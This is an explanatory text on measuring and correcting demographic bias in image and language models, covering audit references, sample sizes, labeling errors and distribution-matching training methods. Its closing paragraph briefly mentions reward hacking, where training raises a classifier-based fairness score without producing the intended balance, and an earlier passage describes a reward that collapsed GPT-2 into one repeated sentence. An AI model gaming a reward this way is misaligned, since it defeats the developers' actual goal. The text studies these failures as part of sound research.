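A skew can grow without any human viewer if one model works from another's output. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested this with a loop of two models in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*. They gave a photograph to LLaVA, a model that describes images, and asked for a short description of the person's emotion or activity. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large then drew a new picture from that description.

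Women made up 59% of the happy faces in one collection of photographs, and 92% of the new pictures after one pass through the loop.

The descriptions themselves were mostly gender-neutral. LLaVA usually wrote "person" or "they", even when the photograph clearly showed a man or a woman. The information about gender therefore disappeared in the middle of the loop, and Stable Diffusion had to supply it again. A simplified formula shows what happens:

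s₁ = q · s₀ + (1 − q) · g

Here s₀ is the share of women in the original photographs, q is the share of descriptions that preserve the person's gender, and g is the share of women that the image model draws when the description doesn't specify gender. If no description preserves it, q is 0 and the new share is g, whatever the photographs contained. If half preserve it and g is 92%, the share rises from 59% to about 76% after one pass and 84% after two. Further passes bring it closer to 92% but never above it.

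The results resemble the case where q is close to 0. Whether the new picture showed a man or a woman barely depended on the original photograph. Agreement between the two was 0.09, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also found that the loop settled quickly, so they used only one pass for their main tests. The jump to 92% is therefore better understood as one model applying its own default than as a small bias that keeps growing with each pass.

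The shares of other groups shrank, with Asian faces falling from 16% of the happy faces to less than 1%. The share of women in pictures of sports went up, so not every change followed a stereotype. A model labeled the gender and race of the people in the new pictures. Its errors could explain some of the differences, but probably not one as large as 33 percentage points.

Bias can also grow when a model learns from people's judgments. In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot showed people sets of twelve faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified sets as "more sad" 65% of the time.

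The researchers traced this to noise. When they trained the network on correct answers with a three-point bias towards "sad", it reproduced the three-point bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same slight bias, it answered "more sad" every time. Because the network had no other useful information, its best way to be right was to always give the more common answer. The same would be true of a model guessing the gender of hospital chief executives.

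A new group of people then saw the biased network's answers while doing the task. Over 300 rounds, the share of their own first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last. People who saw other participants' answers didn't change significantly. This is clearer evidence of accumulation than the hiring experiment provides, but judging sad faces is a very different task from deciding who looks like a surgeon. In a separate task, by contrast, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate.

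### Few pictures, short sessions and fading effects

Even if all these results are correct, they may not apply outside the laboratory. Most people rarely ask an AI model for a picture of a doctor, and they see many doctors elsewhere. Suppose 60% of the doctors someone sees in films, photographs and real life are men, while 90% of those an image model generates are men. If 5% of the doctors they see come from the model, the share of men rises only to 61.5%. If half come from the model, the share rises to 75%.

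But people can see a model's pictures without using the model. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images are in circulation, and many viewers encounter them in advertisements or on social media. The objection is a good reason to doubt large effects on most people today, but it gets weaker as AI images make up more of what people see.

Laboratory exposure is also unusually concentrated. Participants in the financial manager experiment looked at picture after picture of the same profession and then immediately answered questions about it. Some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, or still had the pictures fresh in their minds. This is less of a concern in the hiring experiment, because participants judged different people from those in the AI pictures and had no obvious reason to rate them lower. But it still showed participants eight unusually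 attractive faces in one short session.

The least certain question is how long these effects last. The hiring experiment took place in a single session, and Glickman and Sharot say that further research is needed to establish whether the effects they found endure. The only sign of persistence in these studies is the three-day result from the disputed association test. None of the studies can show that seeing skewed pictures throughout childhood changes who becomes a surgeon.

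Even a brief effect can do lasting damage if it coincides with a decision. If an employer looks through AI-generated headshots and job applications in the same hour, a candidate who misses out on an interview as a result doesn't get it back when the effect wears off.

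## Measuring a pattern: reference, sample and prompts

Experiments on viewers can show how a skewed set of pictures affects people, but an auditor first has to establish that a model's output is skewed. The auditor needs a reference to compare the output with, enough outputs to rule out chance, and prompts that resemble the use being audited. Two careful auditors can reach opposite conclusions about the same model if they choose different references, sample sizes or prompts.

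### Counting, converting and comparing

Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, define social bias as the distance between the associations in a text and a set of reference associations. They measure it in three steps. First they count how often each social group appears together with a concept, such as "surgeon". Then they divide each count by the total to get proportions. Finally they measure how far these proportions are from the reference:

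D = Σ |p_g − r_g|

Here p_g is group g's share of the count, and r_g is its share in the reference. With two groups, D is twice the skew S defined earlier, but the formula also works for three or more.

To automate the counting, Bommasani and Liang search every three-sentence passage that mentions the concept for words from each group's list. A passage counts towards a group only if it contains words from that group's list and none from the others. For eight occupations in Wikipedia, the automatic scores agreed well with human judgments (a correlation of 0.90). Both methods found that Wikipedia associates librarians with men, although most US librarians are women. This is probably because most librarians mentioned in Wikipedia held senior posts, such as Librarian of Congress.

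Suppose a model writes 100 passages about surgeons, of which 80 are about men and 20 are about women. The table compares these counts with three references. The training-data figures are invented, and the workforce figures are for the United States.

| Reference | Men | Women | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Workforce | 78% | 22% | 0.04 |
| Training data | 90% | 10% | 0.20 |

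The same 100 passages are heavily biased relative to the first reference and almost unbiased relative to the second. D also doesn't indicate direction, so the 0.20 in the last row does not reveal that the model wrote about women more often than its training data did.

Bommasani and Liang criticise earlier researchers for treating bias as an absolute quantity. Many of the older measures subtract one group's association from the other's, which implicitly assumes equal shares.

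### Equal shares, the workforce or the training data

An auditor who chooses equal shares needs no statistics and doesn't turn existing inequality into a target. This reference suits requests for imaginary people, such as characters in a story. But the targets depend on how the auditor divides people into categories. With four racial categories, each should make up 25% of the pictures. If the auditor splits one category in two, the target for each falls to 20%, although no picture has changed.

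Workforce shares make more sense when people will take the output as information, as with illustrations for a careers guide. They also let an auditor answer the objection that a model only reflects reality. However, discrimination may have partly shaped the workforce itself. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compares disparities in a model with those in the real world, and notes that the real-world ones include gender pay gaps and racial bias in sentencing. A model that reproduced those disparities exactly would show no difference from this reference.

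The auditor also has to decide which workforce to use as the reference. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of image models, compares pictures of occupations with US employment figures and other pictures with the world's population. The paper describes these references as practical proxies, not universal targets for fairness.

Training data serve a different purpose, which is to find out whether a model changed the proportions it learned from. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, show why this comparison avoids the argument about ideals. Let P_gen be the share of some attribute in the generated pictures, P_data its share in the training data, and P_ideal the share it ought to have. The change in bias is then:

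(P_gen − P_ideal) − (P_data − P_ideal) = P_gen − P_data

The ideal cancels out, so people who disagree about it can still agree on how much the model changed. For the same reason, they can't use the result to judge whether the model's output is acceptable, and a model that perfectly copies a biased archive scores zero.

Comparing a model's outputs with its training data can show whether training amplifies the bias in the data, as researchers often suppose. Bommasani and Liang compared 250,000 texts generated by GPT-2 with its training data and found the generated texts marginally less gender-biased across eight occupations. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison for a commercial model, because most companies keep their training data private.

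Only the last of the three steps uses the reference, so an auditor can report the distance from several references without collecting more outputs.

### Construction workers, scientists and nurses

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) audited four versions of the image model Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. They worded the request for each occupation in five ways and had each version generate 20 pictures per wording. This gave 100 pictures for each occupation and version, and 8,000 in all. Software labeled 76.4% of the people in them as men.

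The table compares three occupations against equal shares and against 2023 US workforce figures. The ranges cover the four versions, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

| | Men in pictures | Men in workforce | Against equal shares | Against workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 97–100% | 96% | 47–50 too many men | 1–4 too many men |
| Scientist | 82–99% | 52% | 32–49 too many men | 30–47 too many men |
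| Nurse | 35–42% | 13% | 8–15 too few men | 22–29 too many men |

The pictures of construction workers nearly match the workforce but are far from equal shares of men and women. The pictures of scientists match neither reference. The pictures of nurses show too few men for equal shares but too many to match the workforce, so a developer who added male nurses to reach equal shares would move the pictures further from the real profession.

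Workforce figures can look more exact than they are. The 52% for scientists combines fields with very different proportions, from physics, where about 80% are men, to psychology, where about 25% are. If most people take "a scientist" to mean a physicist, the version that drew 82% men was nearly right. The official statistics split "cleaner" into two categories, one 29% female and the other 89%, and Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. The pictures showed women 8–20% of the time, which is too low by any of these figures, but the size of the error depends heavily on the figure used.

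Even the finding in the paper's title depends partly on the reference:

| Average over 20 occupations, in percentage points | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from equal shares | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
| Shortfall of women against the workforce | 27.1 | 27.6 | 31.2 | 20.4 |

The newest version is no fairer than the oldest when measured against equal shares, but it is clearly the fairest of the four when measured against the makeup of the workforce. SDXL is the least fair by both standards, so a newer version can be less fair than its predecessor.

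All four models belong to the Stable Diffusion family, and Gupta and Brown left out SD 3.5 and later versions because their hardware couldn't run them. Their only evidence from outside that family is 100 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-image-1, covering five occupations. In those pictures, 80% of programmers were men, compared with 97–100% for the Stable Diffusion versions, but all 20 construction workers were men.

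The check on the labels is also weak. One author checked 50 pictures and agreed with the software on 48. That is less than one picture for each of the 80 combinations of occupation and version, so the check would have missed a tendency to mislabel women in, say, hard hats. Still, labeling errors can hardly explain the largest gaps. If 52% of the scientists in the pictures were really men, the software would have had to label more than 60% of the women as men to produce the reported 82%.

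### How many outputs are enough

With n independent outputs, the usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 100 pictures and a proportion near one half, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures, and reducing it to ±1 point takes about 9,600. In Gupta and Brown's study, 16 of the 80 combinations were too close to 50% to tell which gender the model favoured. For example, 45% of SD 3 Medium's pictures of teachers showed men, which is compatible with a slight preference for either gender.

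Before starting, an auditor can work out how many outputs it would take to detect a difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference four times out of five, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. To compare two groups whose true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of outputs for each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

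The third and last rows of this table come from that formula. The first two come from a similar formula for comparing a single model with a fixed reference.

| What the auditor wants to tell apart | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| A model at 60% from a reference of 50% | About 190 |
| A model at 55% from a reference of 50% | About 780 |
| One model at 55% from another at 50% | About 1,560 from each |
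| A rate of 0.2% in one group from 0.1% in another | About 23,500 for each group |

The number in the last row is so large because harmful answers are rare. Among 23,500 answers to women and as many to men, the auditor would expect only about 47 harmful answers in one set and 24 in the other. OpenAI could look for gaps this small between users with male and female names because it had over a million real prompts. An outside auditor who finds no difference in a few hundred answers can rule out only a large difference.

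These calculations also assume that the prompts are fixed. A margin of ±10 points for "a photo of a scientist" doesn't cover what the model would do if the user asked for "a scientist at work".

### One model, opposite verdicts

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, kept the model the same and changed the prompts. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, with four prompt families. One asked for a description of a job applicant, another for a story, another for an account of an incident at work, and the last for a memo from a human resources department. Each prompt described the person as a Christian or Muslim man or woman. The researchers counted how often the output contained a word from a list of stereotypes, with 200 outputs for each combination:

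| | Job applicant | Story | Incident | HR memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian men | 6.5% | 21.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Muslim men | 1.5% | 23.0% | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| Christian women | 3.0% | 18.5% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Muslim women | 0.5% | 13.5% | 6.0% | 1.0% |

An auditor who flags any group above 5% would flag every group with the story prompts and none with the memo prompts. An auditor who used only the job applicant prompts would report a problem with outputs about Christian men, and one who used only the incident prompts would report a problem with outputs about Muslims.

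Some of this contrast comes from the scoring. The list includes "quiet", "emotional" and "traditional", so a story that mentions a quiet classroom would count as stereotyped. The stories were also about 30% longer than most of the other outputs, which gave the words more chances to appear. The high rates in the story column therefore don't prove that the stories stereotyped all four groups. With 200 outputs, a rate of 5% has a margin of about ±3 points, so 6.5% and 4% may not differ even though they are on opposite sides of the line. The gap between 23% and 4% for Muslim men is far too large to be chance.

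Settings that users never see can also affect the result. In a smaller test, the researchers told a Mistral model that one of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and the other an assistant, and asked it to guess which. They added that Elena liked birdwatching and Philippe did not like travelling. With little randomness in its word choice, the model picked Elena as the manager in 50% of answers and Philippe in 26%. With more randomness, the figures were 26% and 28%. The remaining answers at each setting were unclear. The researchers collected only 50 answers per setting, but an auditor who tried only the first setting would have had no reason to suspect that Elena's lead might disappear.

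Vladimirova and colleagues conclude that unfairness in generative models persists ultimately because of poor evaluation. Their experiments support the narrower claim that a verdict based on one family of prompts may not hold for another. They propose that developers publish a "Fairness Card" listing the prompts, settings, groups and scoring rules behind any claim about fairness. The card would let readers see when two conflicting audits had used different prompts, though it wouldn't make a model fairer.

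### When one image per prompt is enough

In BiasIG, Luo and colleagues wrote 47,040 prompts and generated eight images for each. The score from only one image per prompt was within 0.97% of the score from all eight, which might suggest that auditors need far fewer outputs.

The number of prompts explains this. Suppose an auditor uses m prompts with k outputs each. Let B be the variance between prompts in the true share of men, and W the average variance among outputs of the same prompt. If the auditor picks the prompts at random, the variance of the overall estimate is:

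V = B / m + W / (m · k)

More outputs per prompt reduce only the error from variation among outputs to the same prompt, while more prompts also reduce the error from variation between prompts. For example, an auditor might be limited to 1,000 pictures from a model that shows men in 72% of its pictures, with a standard deviation of 20 points between prompts. Ten prompts with 100 pictures each would give a margin of about ±13 points for the overall share, while 1,000 prompts with one picture each would give about ±3 points.

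The saving applies only to the average, so an auditor who wants to know about one occupation still needs many pictures of it. The prompts also have to cover the different kinds of use, because thousands of variations on the HR memo would not have revealed how Qwen writes stories.

A difference of 0.97% also matters more than it may seem, because BiasIG scores fall in a narrow range. The score is based on the angle between two lists of proportions, and a model that drew only men would still get 85 out of 100 for gender against a reference of equal shares of men and women. The eight models tested all scored between 82 and 90 overall. SDXL scored 0.4 points higher than Stable Cascade, so an error of 0.97%, or about 0.9 points, could reverse their order. One image per prompt is therefore enough to separate the best models from the worst, but not to rank models with similar scores.

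Gupta and Brown's data have the opposite problem, too few outputs for each wording. They found that the share of men varied across the five wordings with an average standard deviation of 9.6 points in the oldest version and 13.3 in the newest, and concluded that newer versions are more sensitive to phrasing. But with only 20 pictures per wording, chance alone could produce a spread of up to about nine points, so most of the oldest version's apparent sensitivity may be noise.

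### When the labels are wrong

Few auditors can label thousands of pictures by hand, and even accurate software can distort a proportion. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, describe the effect with a simple model. Let p be the true share of women, a the probability that the software labels a woman correctly, and b the same probability for a man. The share of women that the software reports will on average be:

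m = p · a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

If software that classifies gender is equally accurate for men and women, its mistakes cancel out when half the pictures show women, but not when one group is rare. If 1% of the pictures show women and the software is right 97% of the time for both genders, it will report 3.9% women, nearly four times the true share. Most of the pictures it labels as women will show men. The same arithmetic applies to any small group, so audits tend to be least reliable for the groups that a model rarely depicts.

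Teo and colleagues had people label thousands of faces generated by StyleGAN2 and compared their labels with those of a classifier that was about 97% accurate. The classifier's estimate of one gender's share was off by 4.98% of the true share. Researchers had reported improvements of only 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32% from methods for making image models fairer, so some of that progress may have been measurement error.

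An auditor who knows a and b can solve the equation for the true share:

p = (m − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

A correction built on this error model reduced the 4.98% error to 0.62%. The correction works only if the accuracy figures hold for the pictures being measured. Software trained on photographs may do worse on generated faces, and its accuracy may vary between occupations.

Race and age can be much harder to label than gender. On 1,000 generated pictures, Luo and colleagues found that CLIP, a widely used image-recognition model, matched human labels 87.2% of the time for gender, 71.4% for race and only 37.9% for age. A model they trained for the task reached 100%, 98.6% and 95.2%. An age audit that relies on general-purpose software could therefore mislabel most individual pictures.

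Zhang and colleagues found larger differences between real and generated pictures for attributes that are a matter of degree. They trained image models on photographs of celebrities and of clothes to generate pictures without a prompt. The same classifier then labeled the generated pictures and a set of real ones, so that its errors would partly cancel. In the celebrity pictures, the share with a clear-cut attribute, such as wearing glasses, differed by 0.71 percentage points on average. For attributes such as "young" or "smiling", the average difference was 3.25 points. The figures for clothes were 0.98 and 4.73.

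The larger changes don't necessarily mean that the models distorted these attributes more. A classifier gives each face a score and applies a cut-off. Hardly any face scores near the cut-off for glasses, because people either wear them or don't. Many faces score near the cut-off for "young", so a model that makes everyone look slightly older can push a large number across it. In this collection, gender was among the clear-cut attributes, while attractiveness and youth were not. For attributes that aren't clear-cut, auditors should therefore compare the full range of scores when possible, as the study of beauty in AI faces did, not just the share above a cut-off.

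### The more tests, the more false alarms

As with StereoTales, an audit with many comparisons will raise some false alarms by chance. Gupta and Brown allowed for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that an audit reports as real. It starts from each test's p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real difference. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies:

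p-value of rank k ≤ 0.05 × k / (number of tests)

That result and all those ranked above it count as significant. Nine of Gupta and Brown's ten tests were significant after this correction. The correction covered only those ten tests, not the 80 separate figures by occupation and version, so about four of the 80 true values probably lie outside their margins of error.

Rules based on the worst group's result need particular care. Suppose a model's true rate of stereotyped outputs is 4% for each of four groups, and an auditor collects 200 outputs per group. If the auditor raises an alarm whenever any group's measured rate exceeds 5%, this will happen more than half the time, because the rule depends on the highest of four noisy figures.

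Unreported tests cause the same problem. An auditor who tries 20 independent combinations of prompts and measures has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference where none exists. A company can also publish results only for the prompt family that its model passes. The best protection is for auditors to choose their prompts and measures in advance and report every result.

### Do artificial tests predict bias in ordinary use?

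Many bias tests use situations that hardly any user would create. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) call these "trick tests" in *Bias in Language Models* and check whether they predict bias in more realistic tasks. In one such test, a physician hires a secretary "because he was overwhelmed with clients", and the model has to say who "he" is. A biased model gets this right more often than the same sentence with "she". Another measures whether the model is more likely to follow "accountant is" with a male or a female word.

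For comparison, the researchers chose three requests that people might really make: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job, a short profile of an imaginary customer, and a simple paragraph for someone learning English. They covered 40 occupations, half mostly male and half mostly female, and counted the pronouns in 30 or 64 outputs for each.

They summarised the counts in three ways. Neutrality is the average distance from equal shares, whichever gender the model favours. Skew is the average lead of men over women, so occupations that lean in opposite directions cancel out. Stereotype is the average lead of the gender that really dominates the occupation. Two imaginary models show how differently these measures can behave:

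| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every nurse is a woman, every engineer a man, and so on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone is a man | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A developer would have to measure stereotype to find the first model's problem and skew to find the second's.

The researchers tested seven models from two families. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased in every artificial test, but in only two of nine comparisons on realistic tasks (three measures on each of three tasks). Choosing a size at random for each comparison would identify the least biased one three times out of nine on average. The results for the other family, Google's Flan-PaLM, were similar. These results fit the later finding that models with almost perfect scores on BBQ still wrote stereotyped stories for StereoTales.

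The study tested so few models that it could have missed a moderate relationship between results on artificial and realistic tests. The models date from 2023, and the study used only one prompt for each realistic task and covered only gender and occupation.

The realistic tasks also agreed poorly with one another, so a developer can't just replace the artificial tests with one realistic task, such as writing bedtime stories. Lum and colleagues recommend a separate evaluation for each use. A company that sells a story generator can do this because it knows what its customers will ask for. The developer of a general chatbot can't test every use, and has to decide which ones are common or risky enough to measure.

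## Why controls on single outputs do not set the pattern

Suppose an audit finds that only 10% of the biographies a model writes are about women, and the developer wants half to be. If every biography passes the developer's filter, the share stays at 10%. It also stays at 10% if the filter blocks one in 20 of the biographies about men and one in 20 of those about women. A more accurate filter wouldn't help, because there is nothing wrong with the individual biographies of men.

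A filter could correct the share only by discarding acceptable biographies. For instance, it could keep all the women's biographies and a random one in nine of the men's, leaving about ten of each from every 100. The model would then have to write five biographies for each one a user receives. The developer would also have to count the model's outputs to get the figure of one in nine, since no single biography reveals it.

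### Rewarding each output

Developers can also change the model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Each reward usually depends only on the output being scored.

Let s be the share of biographies that are about women, and let r_w and r_m be the average rewards for women's and men's biographies. The average reward overall is:

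R = s · r_w + (1 − s) · r_m

R is a straight line when plotted against s, so it can't peak at 50%. If r_w and r_m are equal, R is the same for every s, and the reward does nothing to correct the skew. If r_w is even slightly higher, R keeps rising until s reaches 100%. A developer could stop training when s reached 50%, but would have to count outputs to know when that was.

Unrestrained rewards can also ruin the variety of a model's output. Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write "very positive" text, in one case with a reward that scored positive texts higher the more probable they were under the original model. The trained model wrote the same sentence in all 10,000 samples: "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" The sentence is fluent and positive, so the problem is visible only when samples are compared.

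### Staying close to the original model

Khalifa and colleagues instead start from the proportions they want. Let φ(x) be 1 if biography x is about a woman and 0 if not, and let p be the model they are looking for. Their requirement is:

E_p[φ(x)] = μ

Setting μ to 1 gives a pointwise constraint, and setting it to 0.5 gives a distributional one.

Many models would meet the 50% requirement, including a useless one that wrote only two biographies, one of a woman and one of a man. Khalifa and colleagues therefore look for the model that meets it while changing the original as little as possible. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where a(x) is the original model's probability of producing x:

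KL(p, a) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / a(x))

The ratio p(x) / a(x) is how many times more likely the new model is to produce x than the original is. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio across the new model's outputs. It is 0 if the two models are identical and large if the new model often produces outputs that the original rarely produced.

If only the gender balance changes, going from 10% to 50% women gives a divergence of 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.1) + 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.9), or about 0.51. Going from 10% to 100% gives log(1 / 0.1), or about 2.3. A model that always wrote a single sentence that the original produced once in a million attempts would have a divergence of about 13.8.

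### Deriving the formula

The task is to choose the probabilities p(x) that minimise the KL divergence while meeting two conditions: the average of φ must be μ, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The standard technique, Lagrange multipliers, combines the divergence and both conditions in one expression, with an unknown number for each condition (λ and ν):

L = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / a(x)) − λ · (Σ p(x)φ(x) − μ) − ν · (Σ p(x) − 1)

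At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each p(x) is zero:

log(p(x) / a(x)) + 1 − λφ(x) − ν = 0

Solving for p(x) gives:

p(x) = a(x) · exp(λφ(x)) · exp(ν − 1)

The last factor is the same for every output and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Leaving it out, and writing ∝ for "is proportional to", gives the result:

p(x) ∝ a(x) · exp(λφ(x))

In the example, φ is 1 for women's biographies and 0 for men's, so the formula multiplies the probability of each woman's biography by exp(λ) relative to each man's. The original model writes one woman's biography for every nine men's. Equal numbers require exp(λ) = 9, so λ is ln 9, or about 2.2. The random filter, which reached 50% by keeping one man's biography in nine, changed the ratio by the same factor of nine.

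The formula doesn't change anything within each gender. If a third of the original model's women are actresses, a third of the new model's women will be too. A developer who wanted to weaken that association would have to add a separate constraint.

For a pointwise constraint, λ grows without limit and the outputs that break the rule disappear, while the rest keep their original probabilities relative to one another. A perfect filter has exactly this effect, so it is the ideal way to enforce a pointwise constraint, but it does not change the proportions among acceptable outputs.

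### Training a model to match the formula

The formula gives the relative probability of any finished text, but a language model writes one token at a time. Khalifa and colleagues therefore had to train a new model to match it. For the biographies, the procedure works like this:

1. Generate 20,000 biographies with the original model and record which are about women.
2. Give each one a weight of exp(λφ(x)), and adjust λ until the weighted share of women is close to the target.
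3. Make a copy of the original model to train. Generate more biographies with the original, and weight each by a(x) · exp(λφ(x)) divided by the probability that the generating model gave it.
4. Adjust the copy to make each of these biographies more likely, in proportion to its weight.
5. Check periodically whether the copy is now closer to the target than the model that generates the biographies. If it is, use the copy to generate them from then on.

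At first, the weights are 9 for a woman's biography and 1 for a man's. They become more equal as the generating model approaches the target. The updates in step 5 matter most for rare features, because a model that almost never writes about women gives the training program very few examples to learn from.

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) made this procedure steadier by subtracting the average weight. In the example, that average is initially 0.1 · 9 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.8. A woman's biography then counts for 7.2 and a man's for −0.8, so training makes men's biographies less likely instead of making every biography more likely by different amounts. In one test, the aim was for every text to contain the word "amazing". With batches of 256 texts, the improved method got the word into half of the texts after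 about a million samples, while the original method never got that far.

### The generated biographies

Khalifa and colleagues tested their method in 2020 on a small version of GPT-2 that they had trained on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. A simple rule based on pronouns decided whether a biography was about a woman. In one experiment they set a target only for gender, and in another they set four targets for professions at once:

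| Share of biographies | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | About 36% |
| Art | 40% | About 10% | 31.6% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | About 20% |
| Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

Every share either moved in the right direction or stayed near its target, but the two largest increases fell well short of theirs. The researchers attribute such gaps to the difficulty of getting a model that writes token by token to match the formula. Their choice of λ may also have contributed, because they stopped adjusting it once the squared error was below 0.01. With one target, that permits an error of up to ten percentage points, so the new model's effective target may have been little more than 40% women. This could explain only part of the roughly 20-point shortfall in science.

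They also combined the two types of constraint. When they required every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women, the share of scientists rose from 1.2% to 74.7% and the share of women from 7.4% to 28.8%. A filter could then have removed the remaining biographies of non-scientists, since each of them broke a rule. Correcting the shortage of women would have required more training, or a filter that discarded acceptable biographies of men.

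Training a model with 117 million parameters took up to about 72 hours on two graphics processors. Current models are far larger, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Can a reward for single outputs reach 50%?

Khalifa and colleagues say that methods that reward individual outputs are "incapable of enforcing" conditions on proportions. This is true of the simple reward described earlier, whose average always peaked at one end. But developers often combine a reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximises:

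E_p[r(x)] − β · KL(p, a)

Here r(x) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues prove that the best possible model for this objective is:

p(x) ∝ a(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

If a woman's biography earns a reward of 1 and a man's earns 0, this is the same formula as before, with 1/β in place of λ. Setting β to 1/2.2, or about 0.455, gives 50% women.

With the penalty, the total peaks when the share of women is between 10% and 100%, because the penalty grows faster and faster as the share moves away from 10%. At 10%, the average reward is 0.1 and there is no penalty, so the total is 0.1. At 50%, the total is 0.5 − 0.46 · 0.51, or about 0.27. At 100%, it is 1 − 0.46 · 2.3, which is slightly below zero.

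The claim by Khalifa and colleagues is therefore too strong. An appendix to their paper gives this formula for a rival method, but discusses it only for pointwise constraints. Under the formula, outputs that break the rule never disappear completely, which is a drawback for a pointwise constraint but is what the developer wants for a distributional one.

Korbak and colleagues nevertheless repeat that a reward for single texts can't define a distributional constraint. They have a point, because neither the reward nor the penalty contains the 50% target. A developer who knows that the share is 10% can calculate the β that would raise it to 50%, but one who sets β for another reason, such as keeping the text fluent, doesn't control the share.

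The right strength also depends on the prompt. The next table shows what happens when λ = 2.2, which is correct for a starting share of 10%, is applied to other prompts:

| Women before | Women after, with λ = 2.2 | Value of exp(λ) needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 19 |
| 10% | 50% | 9 |
| 30% | 79% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 90% | 1 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.11 |

The same reward for women is too weak for the most skewed prompt and far too strong for the others. A prompt about nurses whose outputs start at 90% women needs a reward for men instead.

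Errors in the starting measurement carry over into the result. If a developer finds ten women in a sample of 100 biographies, the true share could easily be 6%, and training with λ = 2.2 would then produce about 36% women. A reward for single outputs can therefore set a proportion only if someone has measured many outputs for each type of prompt and chosen the reward's strength accordingly.

### Lawyers in children's stories

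More recently, *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) tested both approaches on a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, which wrote children's stories about people with different professions. Only 18% of the stories that began "Once upon a time there was a lawyer" had a female lawyer, although women made up 41% of US attorneys in 2024. The researchers chose equal shares as the target for each profession.

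They first changed the prompt to ask for male and female characters with equal probability. This reduced the imbalance, but a substantial part of it remained. The instruction against stereotypes in StereoTales had a similar effect.

Next they tried two kinds of training. One, CGM-reward, gives each story a reward whose strength they calculate in advance from samples of the original model's output. The other, CGM-relax, has no fixed reward for each story. It compares the average of a whole batch with the target and penalises the squared difference:

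Loss = (batch average − target)² − chance correction + λ · KL

In this formula, λ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as β did above. The correction is needed because even a balanced model will rarely write exactly half the stories in a small batch about women. Without the correction, the program would count some of this random variation as a fault in the model.

CGM-reward reduced the imbalance slightly more than the method of Khalifa and colleagues while staying equally close to the original model. CGM-relax reduced it more than threefold compared with that method, but moved further from the original model. The researchers saw no loss of quality in the stories.

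They also checked six professions left out of the training. Four became significantly more balanced and two became less so. So a developer who balances the most common professions can't assume that the rest will become balanced too, and would have to measure them.

Changing the proportions can also make individual outputs worse. Smith and colleagues used CGM-relax on an image model that drew too many lions and too few foxes and wolves. The total variation distance from equal shares of six animals fell from 0.306 to 0.101, but a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones rose from 15.9 to 21.0. About 8% of the new pictures showed animals from outside the intended group, and some blended several animals into one. CGM-reward kept the model close to the original but failed to correct the proportions.

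Each of these experiments ran on a single H100, a powerful graphics processor. The hardware is affordable for a company, but CGM-relax may need several training runs to find a good penalty strength.

### Rewards that depend on the rest of the batch

A program can also recalculate the reward during training by counting what the model has just produced. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, describe such a method for image models, called Fair-GRPO. For each prompt, the model generates N pictures and a classifier labels the people in them. If N_k pictures show group k, each of those pictures earns roughly:

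r = log((N − N_k) / N_k)

In a batch with nine men and one woman, the picture of the woman gets a reward of log(9 / 1), or about 2.2, and each picture of a man gets about −2.2. The rewards are reversed if there are nine women and one man, and every picture gets zero if there are five of each. For characteristics with more than two groups, such as race, the program subtracts the average across groups so that a balanced batch still gets zero.

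The method therefore doesn't need a separate measurement before training, and the reward shrinks as the outputs become more balanced. Chen and colleagues report that it made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium considerably more balanced while keeping image quality high. They also looked for reward hacking, in which training raises the score without producing the intended result. This is a risk here because the reward depends entirely on the classifier's labels.

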